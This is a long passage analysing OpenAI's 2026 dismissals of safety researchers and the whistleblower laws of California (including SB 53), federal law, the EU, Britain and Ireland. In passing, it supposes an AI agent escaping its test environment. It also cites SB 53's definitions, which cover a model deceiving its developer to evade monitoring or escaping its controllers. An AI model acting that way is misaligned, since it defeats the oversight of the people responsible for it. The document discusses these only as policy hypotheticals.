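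An employer can have decent reasons for withholding the details of a dismissal from the public. If the researchers did pass on details of the infrastructure, a full public account would pass them on again, and companies tend to avoid making specific accusations against named people for fear of being sued. Neither reason explains why Korbak got nothing in writing. A private letter stating which rule he broke, and on what date, would have revealed nothing he did not already know. At-will employment generally allows OpenAI not to write such a letter, but without one, outsiders have very little to check.

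The two sides' accounts may conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI could well have had a clear general policy, for example that nobody sends infrastructure details outside the company without the security team's approval, while the people working with METR had no clear instructions about what their existing approval covered. Korbak might then have broken the policy while reasonably believing that he was following it. The policy in force when he sent each message, METR's agreement with OpenAI and the messages themselves would do much to settle this. OpenAI presumably has all of these, and METR should have at least copies of the agreement and messages.

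The three researchers are most often called whistleblowers, which doesn't fit their defence well. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send it a demand for transparency. But in the letter, the researchers claim that talking to these outsiders was part of their work, not that they did it to expose wrongdoing. If they are right, they did not leak, and they would not need the law on protected disclosures to show that OpenAI treated them badly. That law may not help them much even if they are wrong, because it depends on who received the information.

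They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring safety auditors inside the company, to preserve the monitorability of its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI answered part of this on 9 October. It agreed that monitorability needs an industry-wide commitment, and said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details soon. It has also denied abandoning its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

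Contracts would help if they specified what evaluators may see and which employees may show it to them. They would do little for someone in Balesni's position, whose contacts were spread across the field rather than limited to one contractor. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still relied on the 9 October statement for OpenAI's side of the dispute.

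### Rivals and journalists

Sharing the same document can mean different things depending on who receives it. In a hypothetical example, a safety researcher writes a four-page note explaining how an AI agent got out of its test environment, with a diagram of the network the agent crossed.

Hardly anyone will defend a researcher who sends the note to a rival company, because doing so violates company rules and ordinary professional loyalty. That is why the allegation against Zoph was so damaging. The exception is safety work that competitors do together. If several companies use similar test environments, the note could help all of them fix the same flaw. Balesni's project presumably put him in touch with people at competing companies, and he could not have persuaded them to accept a common limit without discussing its purpose. Software companies already warn each other about security flaws,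 but mostly through agreed channels, so that one employee doesn't have to decide alone what a competitor should know.

Companies also lose a lot of information to rivals when employees change jobs, even if nobody sends a document. California voids most non-compete agreements, so the researcher could usually leave and join a competitor the next week. They would remember most of the note, and monitoring software can't detect information that leaves this way. Trade secret law would still limit what they could use at the new company.

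Sending the note to a journalist breaks nearly every company's rules, and it is not a general practice among researchers. The usual objection is that the journalist may publish the diagram, making it available to everyone, including attackers. A careful reporter would probably leave it out, but the company can't require that. The public may still benefit if the company has hidden the escape, because a newspaper may be the only recipient that can make it widely known within days.

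Companies employ people to talk to the press, so they do not object to every such conversation. The dismissals became public through reporters. Woo and Palazzolo learned of the 2024 cases from a person who would not be named. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they did not tell the media about their own dismissals. If so, someone else did, and that disclosure was also a leak unless OpenAI had authorised it.

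### Colleagues in the field

Company rules differ most from research practice when the note goes to a trusted researcher at a university or a non-profit. Scientists routinely send unfinished work to a few people who may find mistakes in it, and because AI safety is a small field, many of those people work at other organisations. Balesni helped to found Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI. The three dismissed researchers had also started a position paper on monitorability with people from across the industry before they joined OpenAI. The company hired people who were used to working this way, and may have wanted them partly for their contacts.

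A standard confidentiality rule makes no exception for this custom. It depends on whether the information was public and whether the company approved its release, and a draft sent for comments usually meets neither condition. Researchers try to avoid the problem by removing whatever they think is sensitive, but this means the person who wants the comments also decides what is safe to send. The writer of the invented note might delete the diagram but leave in a sentence from which a knowledgeable reader could work out which supplier's software failed. Aschenbrenner removed the reference to the computing cluster, but OpenAI objected to a date he had left in.

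Companies have a good argument for being strict about what researchers share with outsiders. Some valuable methods are short enough to reveal in conversation, and an academic with an unprotected laptop is an easy target for a spy. But if researchers need approval for every exchange, they will have fewer of them and will miss some mistakes that an outsider would have spotted quickly. OpenAI could reduce the problem by having someone other than the author check each draft within a day or two. It could also publish examples of what staff may discuss freely, which is close to what the dismissed researchers requested when they urged the company to set out how employees may work with outside groups.

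### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator is already an authorised recipient, so the dispute is over how much it may receive. The invented note is the kind of document METR would need after an agent escaped. The researcher might know that METR has permission to study the incident but not whether that permission covers the network diagram. If they ask first, the answer may come after the evaluators have left. A two-day wait for approval would have used up a third of METR's six days inside OpenAI.

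OpenAI can reasonably insist that details useful to an attacker go through a secure channel, even to people it trusts. But it also has a stake in what the evaluators conclude, which makes its decisions about access hard to trust. Blumenthal's office had raised the possibility of a limited audit before OpenAI dismissed Korbak. If a company controls the evidence and can dismiss the employee who supplies it, the evaluator will struggle to tell whether documents are missing for security reasons or because they are embarrassing.

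US securities rules forbid the directors and officers of a public company to mislead its auditor, and the auditor can refuse to approve the accounts if it doesn't get what it needs. METR, by contrast, came to OpenAI by invitation, and the main thing it could do about an unhelpful answer was to mention it in its report. An evaluator therefore depends more than a financial auditor on the goodwill of the person answering its questions, so a dismissal over "the way" someone communicated with METR needs a fuller explanation than most. Korbak may have been careless with secrets, or he may have been more helpful than OpenAI wanted, and the public record is consistent with either.

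### The company's own board

Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI formally warned him for giving board members his memo on security, and that the memo was later the reason he was dismissed rather than warned a second time. Most people would not call sending a memo to a director a leak, because the memo stays inside the company and the board, which supervises the managers, needs to know about serious failures.

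Managers have some legitimate reasons to control what goes to directors. A board that receives forty unsolicited memos a week can't read them properly, and a memo that gives only one side of a technical argument may mislead directors who lack the background. These are reasons to ask an employee to use a particular route or to let a manager add a reply, but they are poor reasons to treat the memo as a breach of confidentiality, because directors are entitled to know about the company's security.

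Korbak and colleagues call the rumoured memo of 2026 "board-level" and "shared", which could mean that someone sent a memo to the board or passed a memo meant for directors to other people. Dismissing someone for the second would be much easier to defend, because directors need to discuss lawsuits, pay and possible mergers in private and should decide who sees their papers.

Whether a recipient is unauthorised depends on who speaks for the company. In Aschenbrenner's case, the managers who objected to the memo were the people whose work it criticised. If employees need their managers' permission to tell directors about a danger, the board will hear mainly about dangers managers are willing to report.

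## When telling an outsider is legally protected

A company can restrict who receives its information, but whistleblower laws protect some disclosures it has not authorized. These laws cover fewer disclosures than most people would guess, and American law is especially strict about who receives them.

### The elements of a protected disclosure

The law usually protects a disclosure only if it comes from a covered worker, concerns a covered subject, rests on the belief the law requires, and goes to an approved recipient. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes how legislators must choose which workers, subjects and channels to cover, and balance those choices against companies' interest in their trade secrets.

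Whistleblower laws normally protect employees. Some also cover contractors, which matters in AI because developers often hire contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Depending on the law, the report may have to concern a legal violation, or a serious danger may be enough. The reporter's belief generally has to be reasonable but need not be correct, so a tester who misreads an ambiguous log in good faith can still be protected.

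Who received a disclosure can decide a case even when no one has examined the other elements of the claim. In 2007 two Boeing auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, complained repeatedly to managers about audit practices they thought were illegal. Neumann then talked to a *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* reporter who came to his home, and Tides later forwarded work emails and internal documents to her. Boeing monitored both men's computers and email accounts, found the messages and fired both men.

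The auditors sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law against corporate fraud. It protects employees who "cause information to be provided" to federal agencies or Congress, and the auditors argued that a newspaper article might lead to information reaching them. Judge Silverman (2011), in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, rejected the argument for the federal appeals court that covers California, reasoning that it would extend the act's protection to disclosures of fraud to virtually anyone. The court did not have to decide whether Boeing's audits were as flawed as the auditors believed. The auditors had earlier complained to managers, who are among the people the act lists, but Boeing dismissed them for talking to the newspaper.

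### California's general law

Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, and the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their staff. *Section 1102.5* (2024) protects employees who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. They may report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. They may also give it to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

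The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which helps safety testers. In a 2023 case about a bartender's unpaid wages, *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's*, the state's supreme court held that a report is protected even if the recipient already knows about the violation. The section also forbids an employer from retaliating because it believes that an employee "may disclose" information. If a security team sees a researcher collecting test reports and the company dismisses her to stop her from going to the attorney general, the company can be liable even though she has not yet sent anything.

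Its main weakness is that it does not cover dangers that break no law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose own tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that staff think are easy to get around, misrepresents the results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired after reporting this to a government agency would have any legal recourse, because it was so unclear whether the company had broken the law. California has since passed an AI-specific statute, SB 53, that fills part of this gap.

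Another weakness is that the section does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, and an AI company can call much of its internal work a trade secret. Federal law does give employees immunity from trade-secret liability when they report a suspected violation in confidence to an official or a lawyer. An employee could argue that such a report violates no confidentiality the law recognises, but immunity from a lawsuit may not protect their job. The safest report describes the violation and leaves out anything a competitor could use.

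Courts have also created some protection, mainly against dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees often cannot predict whether this protection will apply to them, even with a lawyer's help. The First Amendment is little help because it restrains the government, not private employers.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the effect of a stock-market listing

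Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. The Supreme Court recounted in *Lawson v. FMR* that Enron's lawyers had told its officials that the law generally did not forbid them to "quiet" whistleblowers. Congress responded with Section 806 of the act, now *§ 1514A* of the U.S. Code.

The section covers companies that have registered a class of securities under federal law or must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as well as subsidiaries whose results are included in those companies' accounts. It therefore covers Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, along with Alphabet's subsidiary Google. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, became covered when it went public in June 2026.

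Anthropic followed on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq after a record sale of $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private. It had submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents by June, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026), but a draft neither registers securities nor creates a duty to file reports. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the listing is expected in the first half of 2027.

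*Lawson* extended the section to employees of a public company's private contractors, and OpenAI does sell services to public companies. But the case concerned firms that manage mutual funds, and the funds themselves have hardly any employees. The Supreme Court did not settle how far the rule extends beyond such firms, so an OpenAI researcher would be unwise to rely on it.

A stock market listing gives Anthropic's staff protection for reports to several recipients, including any member of Congress. Suppose a researcher writes to a senator that the company told investors a model had passed a safety test it had failed. Section 806 would not have protected an Anthropic researcher who sent that letter in October, but it can protect one who sends it in December. The company cannot use a contract to remove that protection or force the dispute into private arbitration. A researcher who faces retaliation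 must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it.

After the listing, a protected report must still be about fraud or a violation of SEC rules. Releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a fraud on shareholders. But a listed company has to describe its risks to investors in regular filings, so an employee who thinks it is hiding a danger can more often point to a statement that may be false. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues write in *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (2025) that AI staff already have to "attempt to make their concerns relevant to SEC legislation". This protects a warning about a weapon only indirectly, and it fails if the company has been honest with its investors.

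### Dodd-Frank and the need to tell the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers larger remedies than section 806, including double back pay, and does not require the employer to be listed. Private companies can also defraud people who buy their shares, so an OpenAI employee who reports such a fraud to the SEC can qualify for these remedies, although section 806 does not cover the company.

The Dodd-Frank Act protects employees from retaliation as whistleblowers only if they have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, said the company had dismissed him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management, according to Proskauer's *US Supreme Court Holds That Anti-Retaliation Provisions of Dodd-Frank Apply*. He had never gone to the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously held that he was not a whistleblower under the act,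 which defines one as someone who provides information "to the Commission", as SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind* explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) notes that the justices rejected a broader reading that would have covered internal reports.

The result favors employees who go to the government early. Someone who has told both the SEC and a manager can be protected even if the company retaliates only because they told the manager. Someone who tells a manager first, as many companies would prefer, and plans to go to the SEC later could be fired before Dodd-Frank covers them.

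### Federal employees and the MacLean case

US government employees have much more freedom to choose whom they tell. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers "any disclosure" that an employee reasonably believes shows a violation of law or certain other abuses, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Courts have read those words to include disclosures to the press, as Silverman pointed out when he contrasted the Act with Sarbanes-Oxley. The main exceptions are disclosures that a law specifically prohibits and information that an executive order requires to be kept secret for national defence or foreign affairs.

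*Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015, tested the first exception. In July 2003 the government warned its air marshals, the armed officers who guard passenger flights, of a possible hijacking plot. Days later it cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas, apparently to save money on hotels. Robert MacLean, a marshal, complained to a supervisor and to the department's inspector general, without success. He then told a television reporter. Members of Congress objected, and the government reversed the decision within a day. It fired MacLean in 2006 after discovering that he was the source.

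The department argued that its regulations on sensitive security information prohibited the disclosure. The court ruled 7–2 for MacLean. Congress had written "law" in this exception but "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same statute, so an employee did not lose protection by breaking an agency's regulation. Otherwise an agency could have exempted itself from the act by writing a broad enough secrecy rule.

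MacLean's victory does not help employees of private AI companies. A federal employee who tests those companies' models is more likely to be protected, but probably isn't if the disclosure contains a company's trade secrets, because a criminal statute forbids federal employees to reveal them without legal authority.

### Europe's conditions for going to the press

European law usually protects disclosures to the press only as a last resort or in an emergency. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states had to write into their own law, covers contractors, job applicants, volunteers and board members as well as employees. To qualify, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it. The directive applies to reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, public health and data protection, and since August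 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act.

A worker may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. The directive protects going public in two situations. The first is when the worker has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed, which is normally three months but can be six. The second is when the worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may present an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", or that going to the authority would bring retaliation or have little chance of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

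Britain left the EU before it had to adopt the directive and still uses its Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. The act covers danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal. A worker who goes to the press must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must usually have either raised the matter already or had good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The act drops that last condition for an "exceptionally serious" failure. The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances, including who received it. Sending a national newspaper a diagram of a laboratory's defences might fail this test where a summary would pass.

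The European Convention on Human Rights backs up these statutes by protecting freedom of expression in 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the Prosecutor General's Office had dismissed the head of its press office for giving a newspaper two letters suggesting that politicians were interfering in a criminal case. The European Court of Human Rights found that the dismissal violated his rights, and it set out six considerations for such cases: whether he had another effective channel, how much the public needed the information, whether it was authentic, how much harm the disclosure did, whether he acted in good faith, and how severe the punishment was.

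The court applied them to a private company's secrets in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC, had given a journalist 16 documents, mostly the tax returns of multinational companies. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000, partly because they thought the documents added little to an existing scandal. The European court decided that the public interest in the documents outweighed the harm to PwC and its clients. It also accepted that information about lawful conduct can be of public interest if the conduct is objectionable or the public has reason to debate it.

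*Halet* could matter a great deal for AI, because much of what worries safety staff is lawful. But it offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to call a reporter. Halet passed on the documents in 2012 and won more than ten years later, after losing in Luxembourg and in the European court's first decision. A test with six considerations gives judges room to be fair but makes the result hard for an employee to predict.

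### One memo and six recipients

Suppose a researcher writes a two-page memo about a model that her company will release in ten days. Testers got past the model's safeguards, and it gave them expert-level help with making a biological weapon. In its published safety report, the company says the model cannot do this. She has seen the test logs. Her memo contains no trade secrets and none of the model's answers. The table shows her legal position if she works for a large developer in San Francisco, and if she works for its Dublin office, where Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act applies.

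| Recipient | California | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected |
| The board | Probably protected | Protected |
| State attorney general (Ireland: the Protected Disclosures Commissioner) | Protected | Protected |
| Member of Congress (Ireland: a member of parliament) | Unclear, but protected at a listed company if she reports fraud on investors | Protected on conditions |
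| Outside evaluator | Not protected by statute | Protected on conditions |
| Journalist | Not protected by statute | Protected on conditions |

In California, the false safety report matters as much as the dangerous result, because it gives the researcher a violation to report. SB 53 forbids large frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the company had published the result accurately and released the model anyway, section 1102.5 would probably protect none of the six disclosures, and she would have to rely on SB 53 itself. Her position in Ireland would hardly change, because Irish law, like British law, covers reports of a danger to health or safety whether or not the danger is illegal.

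The board is only probably an acceptable recipient because section 1102.5 does not mention directors. Many directors are not employees, but a court would most likely accept that a company's board has authority over everyone who works there. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI formally warned him in 2023 over a security memo he shared with board members. They were probably acceptable recipients, but he would have had trouble claiming protection because weak security is not clearly a violation of any law.

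A single member of Congress may not count as a "government agency", and answering one member's letter is not the same as giving evidence to a committee's inquiry. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI says that term may also exclude members of Congress. Section 806 expressly includes them. A researcher at Anthropic who reasonably believes that the false safety report misled investors can therefore write to her representative with some confidence that she is protected, but an OpenAI researcher with the same memo cannot. In Britain, every member of the House of Commons is an approved recipient, on much the same terms as a regulator.

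Talking to an outside evaluator may be part of a researcher's job, as Tomek Korbak says it was part of his, and then she has not leaked anything. But an employer can dismiss an at-will employee for doing her job, and California's list of recipients does not include evaluators. The EU directive has a gap here too. It protects reports to companies and authorities, and it protects public disclosures, but a confidential conversation with one outside expert is neither. Read literally, the directive might protect the researcher for telling a newspaper but not for telling METR. Ireland avoids this because its conditions apply to any other recipient, not only to the public. A company could also close the gap by naming an evaluator as one of its official channels for internal reports.

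Before going to the journalist, the Irish researcher could report to the commissioner, who passes cases to the right authority, but the model will be out long before the three months are up. To be protected if she told the journalist sooner, she would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger, and she would learn whether it covered her only after losing her job. Her case would be strongest if the company planned to publish the model's weights, because nobody could undo the release. If the company were offering the model only through its own website and could switch it off, a tribunal might decide that she should have given the authority time to act.

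### Bullock's argument against protecting disclosures to private parties

Commenting on the October dismissals at OpenAI, Charlie Bullock wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and that, in his opinion, they "probably shouldn't be" protected, Nolan reports. He added that this did not necessarily make the dismissals right.

The statement about present law is correct for California's whistleblower statutes. Public-policy claims are possible but uncertain, and federal labour law sometimes protects employees who act together over their working conditions. Neither would clearly cover a researcher who sent infrastructure details to a safety group.

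He did not give reasons for his opinion there, but the Institute for Law & AI, where he works, has published an argument that supports it. If a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could acquire a rival's model weights and methods by hiring someone who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publicity about dangerous capabilities could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce them. In comments to a California working group, Bullock and Arnold (2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*) add that a secure government hotline or office could take in warnings without these harms.

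The point about hiring is correct, but it is an objection only to a law that doesn't limit which disclosures it protects. Neither the British act nor the directive would protect an engineer who took model weights to a new employer, because nobody could reasonably think this was necessary to expose wrongdoing. Britain has protected some disclosures to the press since 1999, and DeepMind, now part of Google, grew into a leading AI developer in London under that law. This is evidence that protecting some outside disclosures doesn't ruin the incentive to do research, though the evidence is modest because few employees anywhere go to the press.

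The worry about spreading dangerous knowledge is harder to answer, because a regulator can keep a document confidential but nobody can recall it once it is published. But the objection applies more to certain details than to who receives them. A newspaper can report that a model helped testers with a biological weapon, and that the company denied it, without printing what the model told them. A law could protect only disclosures that leave such details out. Employees would still have to recognise those details, and a researcher who is angry and in a hurry may misjudge them.

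The weakest premise, at least for now, is that the government can act on the disclosures it receives. The SEC's programme shows that an official channel can work very well. According to Bullock and Arnold, it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025. But the SEC has laws to enforce, specialist staff and fines it can share with whistleblowers. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in an AI danger that breaks no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and no federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks. Bullock and Arnold want to broaden the permitted subjects and build up the government's capacity to respond. Their case for leaving out the press would be much stronger after those changes.

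### The argument for the press

The opposing argument starts from the fact that official routes sometimes fail. MacLean tried two before he called a reporter. The Boeing auditors had complained to managers for months. In Guja's case the problem lay in the prosecutor's own office, so he could hardly be expected to rely on reporting it there. None of these men worked in AI, but AI companies and their regulators could fail in the same ways.

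Supporters of press disclosure also have to show that publicity works where going to officials does not. MacLean's story is a strong example, since the government changed course within a day. The most cited AI example is less clear. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down in the face of media coverage, while the law offered "scant protection", according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The case shows that bad publicity can move OpenAI quickly, but not that the press succeeded after a regulator had failed. The dispute was also over a contract whose unfairness any reader could see. A newspaper would find it harder to judge a disputed test result, and the company could say that the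 reporter had misunderstood it.

Employees may also be able to reach the press without legal protection. Most of the anonymous AI disclosures that AIWI collected became public through the press, usually without any clear legal right to disclose. But the collection can't include people who decided against taking the risk. Better tools for tracing sources will also make anonymity a worse substitute for a legal right.

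Under a conditional right, employees must judge whether a danger is imminent or an authority is likely to do nothing, often with only part of the evidence. If they are wrong, much of the harm falls on the company. This seems a good reason to require a report to an authority first, with a short deadline. Three months is too long if a company releases a new model every few weeks. The risk of error is a weaker reason for California's present position, in which an employee who has told the attorney general, waited a year and heard nothing still has no clear right to tell anyone else. The Institute for Law & AI lists the lack of explicit protection for public disclosure in an emergency among SB 53's limitations.

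Bullock's objections are weakest when applied to outside evaluators the company has invited in. These evaluators have usually promised confidentiality, are not competitors, and may understand a test result better than an attorney general's office. Legislators could add them to the list of permitted recipients, for safety concerns within the work they were hired to do, without protecting leaks to rivals or the press.

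## Laws for warnings about AI dangers that break no rule

Whistleblower laws for private companies mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, so adding to the list of who can receive reports would not help an employee who wants to report something legal. A company can build and test a very dangerous AI system without breaking any law. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

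A legislature can protect warnings about danger whether or not anyone has broken the law. It can also make more of the dangerous conduct illegal, so that existing whistleblower laws protect people who report it. California did some of each in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

### New duties that employees can report

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These frontier developers must report certain serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In January 2026 the Institute for Law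 & AI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. Newer models from other companies have probably lengthened the list.

Breaking one of these duties violates state law, so California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports it to the government. Suppose a large developer's framework promises to test every model for help with biological weapons, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. Before 2026, an employee who reported this would have had trouble naming a law the company had broken, but now even a payroll clerk who learns of it can report it with protection.

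The weakness is that each company writes its own framework. A promise to test "as appropriate" is very hard to break, so a company can reduce what its staff may report by promising less. California could demand more detail, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) listed the level of detail as a choice the state still had to make in implementing the law.

According to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, large developers must publish an assessment of catastrophic risk, but they do not have to report the specifics of a risk, update the assessment when they discover a new risk, or act on it before it causes harm. An employee will probably have to report such a risk for the public to hear of it in time.

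### Who may warn of a lawful danger

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code to cover dangers that break no law. According to FindLaw's text of the section, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, or use a contract or policy to prevent the report.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include theft of model weights that leads to injury or property loss, loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a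 materially higher catastrophic risk.

This leaves unclear who is covered. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone in information security helps to prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading would cover a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who trains models and notices one behaving strangely would be protected only under the broad reading, and she would not learn which reading applied until a judge decided, after she had lost her job.

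The section doesn't cover contractors on either reading, unless a court decides that someone who works full-time for one company is really its employee. It doesn't protect staff of outside evaluators either. Ganz and Koch write that legislators cut protections for them from the bill at the last minute, so a non-disclosure agreement may bar an evaluator who finds a serious danger from disclosing it.

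### How large the danger must be

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
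- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out some very large harms. If a model's bad medical advice killed 200 people in 200 separate conversations, the deaths would not count as a single incident, and the advice would not fit any of the three kinds of conduct. The cyberattack provision would not apply if a criminal gang used a model to shut down a city's hospitals, because humans would be directing the model. The Institute for Law & AI also notes that the wording seems to treat a risk of 49 deaths as too small to raise with the government. It calls the threshold unprecedented, since New York's law covers danger to a single person.

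Section 1107.1 is even less likely to protect warnings about smaller harms. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, the section would hardly have covered a warning like hers, because a product that harms children one at a time is not a catastrophic risk as California defines it.

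SB 53 also excludes the federal government's lawful activity. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful activity can still be very dangerous, and gives the example of the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. She also argues that employees would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, but they need only reasonable cause to believe that it is. Even so, they have to consider probabilities that nobody can estimate well, such as the chance that a model which helps with one step of making a weapon will lead to more than 50 deaths. An honest and careful employee may well decide that she isn't confident enough to speak.

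### Recipients, the anonymous channel and lawsuits

Section 1107.1 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The general statute protects reports to any colleague who can correct a violation, but section 1107.1 requires that colleague to be a covered employee. Under a literal reading, an engineer who told a company lawyer about a danger that breaks no law might lose protection, because a lawyer with no responsibility for safety incidents is not a covered employee.

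Large developers must also provide an internal reporting channel that covered employees can use anonymously. At least once a month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing once a year.

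If an employee sends a warning like Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo through the channel, and it concerns a catastrophic risk, the quarterly rule requires managers at a large developer to pass it on to the board, even if they would rather not.

An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she honestly misreads a test result that a careful colleague would have understood, and the company finds out who she is and dismisses her, she has no claim under section 1107.1, even though she used the channel correctly. The Institute for Law & AI adds that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies to look for the author of an anonymous report. If only 40 people may use the channel and the report describes a test that six of them ran, the company can easily narrow its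 search to those six.

If an employee sues under section 1107.1 and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief before the trial if there is reasonable cause to think the company broke the law, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force while the company appeals. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

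It is less clear what else she would win. Luskin complains that the section does not mention back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, while the Institute for Law & AI expects that an employee could recover damages. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower provisions, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. Even the smallest company that counts as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. The fine is therefore unlikely to deter these companies, so deterrence has to come mostly from lawsuits and bad publicity.

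Employers can also still require employees to take such disputes to private arbitration. California could hardly have forbidden this, because federal arbitration law overrides most state bans of this kind, and only Congress can change that law.

### Is the protection an illusion?

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to these provisions narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law as a whole to lobbying by the technology industry. Luskin similarly concludes from the law's text that its qualifications make the protections "all but unusable". She thinks dismissed employees might do better with an ordinary claim that their dismissal violated public policy.

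The Institute for Law & AI is more positive about SB 53, calling it a partial success mainly because employees can now report many more safety problems to the authorities. Ganz and Koch call the new rights "unprecedented" despite their complaints. They also argue that much depends on how California carries out the law, since the Office of Emergency Services can demand detailed assessments from companies and the attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert.

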